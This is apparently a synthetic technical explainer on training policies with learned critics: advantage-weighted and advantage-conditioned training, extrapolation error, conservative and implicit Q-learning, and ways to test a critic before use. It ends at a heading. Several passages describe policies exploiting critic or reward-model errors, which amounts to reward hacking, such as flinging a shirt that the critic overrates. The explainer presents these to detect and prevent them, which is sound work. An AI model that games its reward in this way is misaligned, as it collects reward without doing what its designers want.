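# Advantage-weighted and advantage-conditioned training, and the risk of optimising against a learned critic

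## What a critic is and how its estimates reach the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without showing it the right answer. The score often comes only after hundreds of small decisions, so a learned model called a critic predicts, from any point along the way, how well things will turn out. Advantage-weighted and advantage-conditioned training both use these predictions to train a new model to imitate recorded behaviour selectively, since the recordings mix good actions with bad ones. Advantage weighting makes the better actions count for more in training. Advantage conditioning labels each action as better or worse during training, then gives the model the "better" label when it is in use. Engineers apply these methods to robots and language models, and the resulting systems can inherit the critic's mistakes.

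### The basic quantities

Suppose people have steered a two-armed robot by remote control through several hundred attempts to fold a T-shirt. The recordings include neat folds, dropped sleeves and long searches for a hem. At each moment the robot is in a state *s* (its camera images and joint positions) and takes an action *a* (the next short stretch of movement). The policy, π(a|s), is the model that chooses the action by giving every possible action a probability in each state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A reward is a number that the training process receives at a step, and the return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Some methods discount later rewards so that they count for less.

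In *ReCal-VLA* (2026), a robot folds T-shirts for a single pass-or-fail outcome. Suppose, similarly, that the only reward is 1 at the end for a good fold and 0 for anything else. The value V(s) is the expected return when a given policy acts from state *s* onwards, which here is the chance of success. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action *a* and then follows the same policy. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

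A policy facing a flattened shirt might grip the hem 75% of the time and the middle of the cloth 25% of the time. The hem grip leads to a good fold 70% of the time, and the middle grip 30%. Then V = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the hem grip has an advantage of +0.1 and the middle grip −0.3. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the advantages sum to zero, because an advantage only compares an action with the policy's own average. A positive advantage therefore doesn't prove that an action is good, since a mediocre grip also has one if the policy's average is low enough.

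The value means something different under other rewards. In *π*0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) gave their robot a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty for ending in failure. Their value function therefore estimates the number of steps left until success, and a fast fold scores higher than a slow one.

V and Q are determined by a policy and its environment. The critic is a neural network that estimates them, and the quality of its estimates depends on the data. The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced that data, and it is often a mixture. Amin and colleagues, for example, pooled human demonstrations, human corrections and episodes from earlier versions of the robot's own policy. The support of μ is the set of actions to which it gives non-negligible probability. If nobody in the recordings folded a shirt by flinging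 it into the air, that action is outside the support, and the critic can only extrapolate its value.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ).

The KL divergence of a new policy π from the behaviour policy μ, KL(π‖μ), is zero when the two agree. If π grips the hem 95% of the time and μ did so 75% of the time, the divergence is about 0.14 (with natural logarithms). It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to an action that μ never takes, so a penalty on KL divergence is a natural way to keep a policy close to its data.

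### What plain imitation copies

The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, the standard form of imitation learning, which needs no reward. It adjusts the policy to make each recorded action more probable in the state where it occurred. Every example counts equally, so the policy also learns to drop sleeves, in proportion to how often that happens in the recordings.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training a robot to fold real shirts from 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality. Each method fine-tuned the same pretrained policy, which was then tested twelve times from each starting position. Plain imitation of all the data produced a policy that folded 1 shirt of 12 from flat and none from crumpled. Keeping only demonstrations that took under two minutes, which left 20 hours, raised the count to 7 from flat but still gave none from crumpled.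 Using all 200 hours, with each example weighted by a learned estimate of progress, gave 10 from flat and 8 from crumpled. With only twelve trials per position, the difference between 7 and 10 from flat could be luck, but the difference between 0 and 8 from crumpled is hard to explain by chance.

Duration was a poor measure of demonstration quality. Chen and colleagues think it failed to pick out demonstrations that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a shirt is flat enough to start folding. *WARP-RM* (2026) sorts its own shirt-folding data by duration and describes the slowest tier as having more hesitations and more recoveries. Discarding the slowest demonstrations would remove both, although recoveries are of some use in training a robot.

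Imitation has another weakness, which Physical Intelligence explains in *π*0.6* (2025), its plain-language account of the project. A robot that makes a small error lands in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a larger error is more likely, so the errors compound. Practice would supply the missing situations, but a robot that merely imitates its own practice repeats its mistakes. Training therefore has to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and the final outcome alone is a poor guide to which were which. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot struggles to insert an espresso machine's portafilter because it grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier. With a good critic, the predicted value drops at the bad grasp, and the change in value over an action serves as an estimate of that action's advantage.

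### Objective, reward, reward model and critic

The literature uses overlapping names for four different things, and a person's ability to check them differs a good deal.

| | In shirt folding | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | What people want: a neat fold, an undamaged shirt, no long wait | Look at the finished shirt |
| Reward signal | The number training receives, such as 1 for a fold that meets the written criteria | Read the rule and relabel a sample of episodes |
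| Reward model | A network that scores the outcome or behaviour in place of a person or a rule | Compare its scores with fresh human judgements |
| Critic | A network that predicts the return still to come from a half-folded shirt | Let the policy finish from there many times and average the returns |

Even an accurate reward signal leaves out some aspects of the task. For their basic laundry task, Amin and colleagues counted an episode as a success if one item lay folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. Human raters judged several aspects of quality, which the team combined into one label. For a separate experiment, the team tightened the rule to require that the collar face up, a detail their existing policy often got wrong. A person can spot such a gap by looking at the shirt, and can then rewrite the rule.

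The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models as proxy objectives. Reward models for language models usually learn from pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. The model gives each answer a score *r* and is trained so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Developers test reward models on comparisons that were not used in training, and public benchmarks exist for this.

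The source of the fresh judgements matters. Chen and colleagues tested their progress model on unseen human demonstrations and on 36 robot episodes. They also trained a version without "rewound" video, clips run partly backwards so that the model sees progress being lost. This version was slightly more accurate on the demonstrations, with a squared error of 0.008 against the full model's 0.009. But when the models had to sort the robot episodes into successes, partial successes and failures, it got 30 right and the full model got 35. The demonstrations contained no deliberate failures, so they were a poor test of whether a model notices failure.

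The correct value of a state depends on the policy that acts from it. A half-folded shirt has a high value under a skilled policy and a low one under a clumsy policy, so the critic's target changes whenever training changes the policy. Nobody can tell by looking at the shirt whether its value is 0.6 or 0.4. Measuring the value requires repeated attempts, and the recordings contain none for actions outside the support of the data.

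*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that authors often use "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably, but it uses the first for a model that rates the step just taken and the second for one that rates the prospects from there. The distinction matters for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning, because a line of algebra can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

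Reward models and critics are not always distinct. Ordinary reward models learn to score only the last token (word or piece of a word) of an answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) adds training terms that push the score at every earlier token towards the expected final score given the text so far, which makes the reward model a value function as well. Halfway through an answer, the ordinary model's scores picked the better of two answers 50% of the time, which is chance level, while the modified model's scores did so 88.9% of the time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does the reverse, freezing a trained critic and using it as the only reward. Chen and colleagues trained their "reward model" on annotated stages of folding, without returns, but they use it as a critic, taking the rise in its score over a movement as an estimate of advantage.

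A reward model can be wrong about what people want. A critic that learns from its scores can inherit that error and add its own by wrongly predicting what will happen next.

### Routes from critic to policy

Researchers call the step from a trained critic to a better policy policy extraction. There are five main routes:

- Weight the examples, so that the policy imitates all of them but each in proportion to an increasing function of its advantage, usually an exponential.
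- Discard the examples with low advantage and imitate the rest.
- Label every example by its advantage, train on all of them, and give the policy the good label when it acts.
- Follow the critic's gradient, which means changing the policy's actions in whatever direction raises the critic's score.
- Sample several candidate actions, take the one the critic rates highest, and, if desired, train the policy on those choices.

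The routes differ in how far they let the policy stray from the recorded data. Weighting changes how much each recorded action counts in training, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) points out that the reweighted data stay strictly within the support of the original data. Following the critic's gradient has no such limit of its own and can lead the policy to actions outside the data. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) sorts earlier methods into weighted cloning, gradient methods and methods that choose among sampled actions. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compares the same families and finds that the usual versions share the principle of raising the value while staying close to the behaviour policy, "to avoid the exploitation of erroneous critic values".

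The safety concern is that the policy will exploit the critic's errors. All five routes push the policy towards whatever the critic rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake, and with enough optimisation a rare behaviour that the critic overrates can become common. Researchers have begun to measure this directly. *CriticHack* (2026) trains simulated robots on learned visual rewards, then uses simulator data hidden from the reward models to check whether the robot stacked the right cube or a decoy.

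### From reward-weighted regression to current systems

The weighting idea predates the neural networks that now use it. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn its own motor commands. Many different commands produce the same hand movement, and the reward was higher for those closer to a default behaviour. Building on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, they turned each reward into a positive weight and fitted the commands by weighted regression, a form of curve fitting in which some points count more than others. A simulated arm with three joints came close to the mathematically optimal commands after about two hours of training. Each action was rewarded immediately, so the method didn't need a critic to predict future rewards.

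In longer tasks, weighting by reward alone is flawed because a poor action taken in a fortunate state still collects a high return. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a learned estimate of the state's value, V(s), from the return, so that the weight depends on the advantage. On a simulated four-legged walker, the method scored 5,067, compared with 181 for reward-weighted regression. The method included other changes, but removing the subtraction noticeably hurt performance, and the subtraction and the reuse of old data were its two most important ingredients. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it scored 4,996, while the best rival scored 8,048. Peng and colleagues note that when the method learns from a fixed set of recordings, it amounts to behavioural cloning weighted by advantage.

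Robotics research still uses that form. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) weights demonstrations of mixed quality by the predicted gain in progress, as Chen and colleagues did. Amin and colleagues used labels instead of weights to keep the bad examples in training.

Early training of language models on human preferences commonly used PPO, an algorithm that needs a critic alongside the reward model. That critic is typically a second network as large as the policy. Then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after that, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. A reward model can still supply the scores in a system without a critic, so dropping the critic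 does not by itself remove the learned evaluator.

Critics have since come back into favour, because a good one can assign credit token by token from a single answer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* finds that PPO generally leads when training batches are small, and that GRPO often catches up with larger batches and then needs less computation. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) matched or beat a group-based method on mathematical reasoning while sampling one answer per prompt. The usual recipes for training with a critic are often unstable. Their remedies include confining the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, fitting it to observed returns, and letting it see a reference answer that the policy never sees.

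## Training the critic and testing it before the policy relies on it

The value of a half-folded shirt depends on who finishes folding it, so a critic's designers must first decide whose performance it should predict.

### Whose value the critic estimates

The simplest value function to learn is that of the behaviour policy. Designers can fit V(s) to the return that followed state s in each recorded episode. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and Physical Intelligence used it to train the critic for its robots. The targets are observed returns, so the critic's own errors can't affect them, but they are noisy. If success returns 1 and failure returns 0, a state with a 60% chance of success has a value of 0.6, but each episode gives a target of 1 or 0. The critic therefore needs many episodes to average out the noise.

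Temporal-difference learning updates the critic's estimate after each recorded step, before the episode ends. It moves the estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the critic's own estimate for the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count in full. Using the critic's prediction in its own target is called bootstrapping. This makes the target less noisy, but it also adds any error in the critic's estimate for s′.

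For action values there are two standard versions:

- SARSA uses the target r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the recording shows next. It estimates the behaviour policy's value.
- Q-learning uses r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), which assumes the best available action from s′ onwards. It estimates the best achievable value.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook task that shows how much the choice of target matters when training a critic. The shortest path to a goal runs along a cliff edge, and the learner sometimes takes random steps to explore. Q-learning learns the path along the edge because its targets ignore these random steps, while SARSA's targets account for them, so it learns a longer path further from the edge.

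Q-learning is attractive when the recordings vary in quality, because it values an action by the best outcome that could follow it. Monte Carlo and SARSA value an action by what the demonstrators went on to do, so if they usually botched the second fold, even a perfect first fold gets a low value.

The designers must also choose the form of the prediction. In regression, the network outputs one number, and training reduces its squared distance from the target. In classification, the designers divide the range of possible returns into bins, and the network outputs a histogram that gives each bin a probability. The estimate is the probability-weighted average. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tests histogram methods on Atari games, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation, and Physical Intelligence's critic also uses bins. When returns count the steps to success, a histogram can distinguish a state that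 reliably leads to slow success from one that leads to either quick success or failure. When the return is only pass or fail, the histogram carries no more information than its mean. Neither form helps with actions that are missing from the data.

### How Q-learning spreads an error backwards

Suppose the robot has gripped the hem of a shirt. Everyone in the recordings then folded slowly, which worked 60% of the time. Flinging the shirt into the air would work 5% of the time, but nobody in the recordings tried it. The critic still has to estimate its chance of success, and it estimates 90%.

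1. Training picks a recorded step in which the robot gripped the hem of a flat shirt. The reward was 0.
2. To build the target, Q-learning scores the possible next actions and takes the maximum, which is the 0.9 for flinging.
3. The value of gripping the hem moves towards 0.9, although 0.6 is the best that anyone achieved from there.
4. On later passes, the steps that led to the flat shirt get targets built on that 0.9, and the error travels back towards the start of the episode.
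5. The 0.9 for flinging stays where it is, because no recorded outcome contradicts it.

So the critic ends up wrong about ordinary recorded actions too, and a policy that maximises its scores will fling the shirt.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced it to three related causes. The data may not contain the action at all. They may contain too few examples to show how often an action leads to each possible next state. Or they may contain the action so rarely that training mostly fits the critic to other actions. Even if the critic does not overestimate on average, taking a maximum favours whichever estimates happen to be too high.

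The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm whose policy follows the critic's gradient. In the most informative test, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same stored experience, but only the first agent acted to collect it. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Training on a varied dataset of a million steps didn't fix the problem. When the agent trained on a million steps from an expert, it quickly drifted to actions that the expert never took and failed to learn.

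An agent that can act gets a chance to correct such mistakes, because it can fling the shirt, see the result, and lower its estimate of that action's value. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets this chance because it can't try the action.

### Staying inside the data, or marking down what lies outside it

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to take the maximum over fewer actions. They trained a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, sampled candidates from it, allowed small adjustments to them, and selected the one with the highest critic score. They proved that a version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data, for finite tasks without randomness.

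Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic's training loss instead. With κ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

κ · ( E[Q(s,a) for a from π] − E[Q(s,a) for a from μ] ) + ½ · E[(Q(s,a) − target)²].

The last term is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The bracketed penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy π would choose and raises the values of actions that the behaviour policy μ took. It is zero when the two policies agree, but if π starts to favour flinging, it lowers the value of flinging.

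Kumar and colleagues prove that if κ is large enough, the critic's average value for the policy is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The critic can still overestimate single actions, especially common ones. Removing the upward push extends the bound to every action but makes the critic more pessimistic. The proof assumes that μ gives every action some probability, but it gives the fling none, so for the most worrying actions the evidence has to come from experiments. In those experiments, the method often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods, and it was the only one to beat plain imitation on several datasets of human behaviour.

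Implicit Q-learning avoids asking about unseen actions in the first place. It trains two networks, using recorded actions only. Q learns from the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. V learns from Q with a lopsided squared error called the expectile loss, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines as

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

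The indicator 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, positive and negative u count equally, and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. Above 0.5, actions better than V(s) count for more and pull it upwards. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the maximum value "supported by the actions in the data" (*HOFLON*, 2025, a paper on industrial process control). Q uses the symmetrical loss, so it averages over random outcomes after an action, and the optimism applies only to the choice among actions.

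For the flat shirt from before, the hem grip is worth 0.7 (75% of the recordings) and the middle grip 0.3 (25%). The value is 0.6 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.69 at τ = 0.9, so raising τ shrinks the hem grip's advantage from +0.1 to about +0.01 and lowers the middle grip's from −0.3 to about −0.39. The advantages no longer average out to zero, and only actions among the best recorded ones get a positive advantage. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high cut the total return by 16.2%, presumably because a value near the maximum depends on few examples and picks up their errors.

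This protection applies only during the critic's training. If a policy later outputs an action that isn't in the dataset, the Q network will still score it, but training hasn't constrained that score.

### When the critic is a baseline and when it is the training signal

A critic can be badly wrong and do little harm, or slightly wrong and teach the policy to pursue its errors. The difference lies in how training computes the advantage. Two common formulas are

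A = R − V(s)

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where R is the return that the policy actually collected from s onwards.

In A = R − V(s), the critic is only a baseline. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy in proportion to A · ∇log π(a|s), where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. For any baseline b(s), right or wrong, the average contribution over the policy's own actions is

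E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A poor baseline makes the updates noisier, but the policy still learns to maximise R.

Suppose the critic outputs V(s) + e(s), where e(s) is its error. The second formula then gives the correct estimate plus γe(s′) − e(s). The e(s) term cancels as before, but the γe(s′) term doesn't, because the action affects which state comes next. Training therefore pushes the policy towards states that the critic overrates, much as if reaching them earned extra reward.

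Most language-model training with a critic uses a blend of the two, generalised advantage estimation:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

This equals the second formula at λ = 0 and the first at λ = 1, where the intermediate values cancel in pairs. When answers are long, even a λ close to 1 can make the estimate depend heavily on the critic. At λ = 0.99, the final reward's weight a thousand tokens earlier is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. When Qi and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.99, a stable training run became unstable.

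More data doesn't remove this kind of error. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* approximates how well an update agrees with the true direction of improvement as c/√(1 + ν/B), where B is the number of attempts in the batch and ν measures their noise. Larger batches shrink the noise term, but agreement can't rise above c, and bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers c. In the mathematics experiments, the critic-free GRPO overtook the PPO version that bootstrapped most at batches of about 1,000, but only matched the two that bootstrapped less.

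Bootstrapping can still be useful, because it can locate a mistake from a single attempt if the critic is right. In an example from a paper on language-model critics, discussed below, the predicted chance of solving a problem is 0.6 until step 4, where the model makes a conceptual error, and 0.1 afterwards. If the answer turns out wrong, R − V gives both step 4 and the correct step before it an advantage of about −0.6. The second formula gives step 4 about −0.5 and the correct step about 0.

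A little bootstrapping often helps. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) chose λ = 0.999888 so that the final reward kept about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. This clearly beat λ = 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles.

The baseline argument also holds only on average. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a finite batch the critic's errors can still shift the update. They can also change which examples are affected by PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update moves the policy. Many programs then rescale the advantages within each batch. Qi and colleagues found that this rescaling amplifies leftover noise once the policy is nearly optimal, and that subtracting the batch average can turn a small positive advantage negative.

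The more important limit for the methods in this report is that the cancellation holds only for policy gradients. Under advantage weighting with exp(A/β), an error e(s) in the baseline multiplies the weight of every example in that state by exp(−e(s)/β). The actions keep their relative weights, but the state as a whole counts too much or too little. Under advantage conditioning, an overestimate of V(s) can push the advantages of good actions below the threshold, so that they are labelled bad.

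In *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue that process reward models are prone to reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the designers wanted. They say value modelling is "resistant to reward hacking and robust to imperfect models" because value estimates serve as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation.

With the finite-batch caveats above, the argument holds for their own experiments, which used λ = 1 and a reward for correct final answers. The resistance comes from λ = 1, not from value modelling itself. At a lower λ, the same critic's errors would enter the objective, and if the critic chose between candidate answers, the baseline argument wouldn't apply. A baseline also doesn't correct errors in the reward R. If a reward model overrates confident wrong answers, a policy trained with a perfect critic still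 learns to give them.

### Critics for language models in 2026

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models still relies on Monte Carlo returns. They found no methods that train the policy by following a critic's gradient, which takes too much computation with a large critic. So when these systems have a critic, it mostly reduces noise. Several groups showed in 2026 that ordinary critics do this poorly.

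Li and colleagues identified a failure they call value flattening. They stopped a model partway through a mathematical answer, let it finish many times from that point, and took the success rate as the true value. The true value often jumped between neighbouring steps while the critic's prediction barely changed, and sometimes it moved in the wrong direction.

Part of their explanation is that PPO usually trains the critic to predict the same final result R at every token. With vₜ for the prediction at token t and v̄ for the average prediction over an answer of T tokens, the loss splits into

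(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within an answer, so it pulls them towards flatness when each answer supplies only one outcome. Over unlimited data, squared error is still smallest at the true values, even if those vary within the answer. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all their context, so training on every token repeats almost the same update.

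Their remedy trains the critic at only three points in an answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth near the end of long answers. On seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. So supervising fewer tokens is not enough, and the spacing seems to matter more than the variance penalty alone would suggest.

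Shan and colleagues blame the architecture. An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in one pass. They tested such critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones were not reliably better. Their generative critic is a language model that reasons in text and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. They first trained it on reasoning written by GPT-5 and then rewarded it with 1 − (R − v)², where v is its prediction. Its mean squared error was 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same information about the policy.

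The policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Two more runs with the ordinary critic raised its average to 50.9%, while the generative critic had only one run. The gain was therefore about one point, and each iteration took 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO.

Venkatraman and colleagues made prediction easier by giving the critic information withheld from the policy. Their privileged value function might receive the correct answer to a puzzle, or the policy's other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. The baseline stays unbiased if this extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets that condition, but the current attempt's later tokens and final reward don't.

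In all four of their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model at λ = 1, the privileged critic led to higher rewards than the ordinary one. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the privileged critic saw the completed grid. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed correctly. On a small set of training problems, however, Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on new problems rose faster when the critic could see the answer, but also peaked and began to fall earlier.

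For teams without privileged information, Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a mixed baseline as a hedge against a poor critic. It is (1 − ρ) times the average reward of the other attempts plus ρ times the critic's value. The weight ρ starts at 0, and its value for each batch depends on how well the critic predicted returns in earlier batches. The mixed baseline beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in that comparison, but the plain group average beat both on Sudoku.

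A critic can also go wrong because of data left out of its training. Many teams discard answers that hit the length limit. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (*EasyPPO*, 2026) found that if neither the policy nor the critic trains on these answers, training maximises reward among finished answers only, and the share of unfinished ones can grow while the measured reward improves. They drop the cut-off answers from the policy's data but keep them in the critic's. They also give less weight to prompts with very noisy outcomes, which can otherwise dominate the critic's updates.

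### Tests to run before the policy uses the critic

Calibration is the easiest property to test. A team sets aside whole episodes, groups their states by predicted value, and compares each group's predictions with the actual outcomes. If states rated near 0.8 end in success 55% of the time, the critic is too optimistic about those states. A conservative critic should underestimate success because its training deliberately lowers values, so its outputs aren't reliable as success rates.

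Explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), is a popular summary of a critic's accuracy, where V is the critic's prediction and R is the target it is compared with. Qi and colleagues first used a bootstrapped target that contained the critic's own earlier predictions, and explained variance rose close to 1 while training was unstable. It became realistic when they used observed returns instead. Even with observed returns, explained variance can't detect a constant error, because adding 0.2 to every prediction leaves the variance of R − V unchanged. A perfect critic also scores well below 1 when outcomes depend on luck.

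Good calibration across episodes is weak evidence that a critic can judge choices within one. In Li and colleagues' runs, the ordinary critic got better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones during training, but its predictions varied less within each answer. They tested this on 64 answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 intermediate points per answer, over 150,000 in total.

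Advantage weighting and conditioning depend on comparisons between actions in the same state, so ranking deserves its own test. Shan and colleagues generated several possible next passages from the same point, estimated each one's true value from 32 continuations, and counted how often the critic's favourite was the best:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
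| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even the better critic failed to pick the best of eight candidates two times in three. Some of those misses may be harmless because the chosen candidate was nearly as good as the best, so a team should also record how much value each wrong choice loses. The test is practical for language models because anyone can restart one from the same text. A robot team would have to return the shirt to the same half-folded position for each attempt, or use a simulator.

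The test data also need to include every kind of failure the policy produces, such as timeouts and cut-off answers. Chen and colleagues compared progress models and showed that clean demonstrations can't replace these failures.

A team can first test the critic on unfamiliar actions without running the robot. It can have the critic score random movements, or movements recorded in quite different situations, and count how often one outscores the action that a person took. If the team inspects those high-scoring movements and finds an absurd one, it has caught the fling problem before any policy has learned from it. A short supervised trial gives stronger evidence, because the team can compare the return the critic predicted for the new policy with the return the policy collected. In the Hopper experiments, that comparison exposed the diverging values.

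Comparing a critic's error with that of the best constant guess on each dataset helps show whether the critic is skilled or the outcomes are just easy to predict. If a policy fails at nearly everything in a dataset, a critic that always predicts failure will have a small error. Shan and colleagues' ordinary critic had a squared error of 0.067 on problems like its training data and 0.058 on science questions from another field, but the lower error may not mean that it was better at judging the science questions. The generative critic's error on the science questions was 0.030, about half the ordinary critic's, and that comparison is fair because both were tested on the same questions.

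These results apply only to the policy that produced the test data, so the team has to collect new episodes and repeat the tests whenever training changes the policy.

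## Weighting and filtering examples by advantage

The most cautious way to use a critic is to keep imitating the recorded actions but give more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage, A. The usual weight, exp(A/β), comes from maximising improvement over the behaviour policy while limiting how far the new policy moves from it.

### Deriving the exponential weight

Let J(π) be the expected return of a whole episode under policy π. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gain over the behaviour policy μ in terms of advantages:

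J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ) ], with π choosing the actions.

The advantages are still those of μ. Without discounting, an action's advantage is the average of rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) over the possible rewards and next states. Adding these terms along an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves the return minus V(s₀). The average of this difference over episodes from π is J(π) − J(μ).

Peng and colleagues aim to maximise this gain. It depends on which states π visits, and nobody knows that before running π, so they average over the recorded states instead. This approximation is good only while π stays close to μ, so they require the average KL(π‖μ) to stay below a limit ε.

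The limit can be turned into a price. If each unit of KL divergence costs β, the best policy in each state maximises

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − β · KL(π‖μ),

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

A(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ) − c(s) = 0,

where c(s) is the same for every action in that state. Solving for π gives

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β).

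The normaliser Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action that μ never takes keeps a probability of zero, however highly the critic rates it.

So far π* is only a formula, and using it directly would require μ(a|s), which nobody can write down for a human demonstrator. The last step trains a network π_θ to resemble π* by minimising KL(π*‖π_θ). This is the same as maximising the average of log π_θ(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. Drawing from π* is in turn equivalent to drawing from μ and weighting each draw by exp(A/β)/Z(s), and the recordings already are draws from μ. Apart from the normaliser, training therefore maximises

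Σ exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s) over the recorded pairs (s,a),

which is behavioural cloning with a weight on each example.

Because μ has dropped out, weighted imitation keeps the policy near the data without a separate model of μ. This also makes it suitable for robots that keep practising. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) wanted a policy that starts from recordings and then improves through its own experience. Earlier methods kept the policy close to μ by training a model of μ. On a simulated running robot, that model fitted the data worse as new practice came in, and the policy tied to it improved slowly.

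### Four actions at two temperatures

Suppose the policy μ takes four actions equally often in some state, and their advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. At β = 1 their weights are e² ≈ 7.39, 1, 0.37 and 0.37. Dividing each weight by the total, 9.12, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows two filters, which either keep or discard each action.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected advantage | KL from μ | Effective sample size |
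|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weights, β = 1 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | +1.54 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Weights, β = 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002, 0.002 | +1.95 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| Keep A ≥ 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Keep A > 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 1.39 | 1 |

Effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an example's weight, estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted set. At β = 1, 10,000 recorded steps like these have an effective sample size of about 3,700. Halving β raises the expected advantage by about a quarter but makes the policy learn almost entirely from one of the four actions. If that action's estimated advantage of +2 is wrong, nearly everything the policy learns in this state will be wrong.

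The exponential weights at β = 1 and the filter that keeps A ≥ 0 give policies with almost the same KL divergence from μ, but the weights raise expected advantage by 50% more. This is consistent with the derivation, which shows that the exponentially weighted policy has the highest expected advantage of any policy with the same KL divergence.

### From the formula to working code

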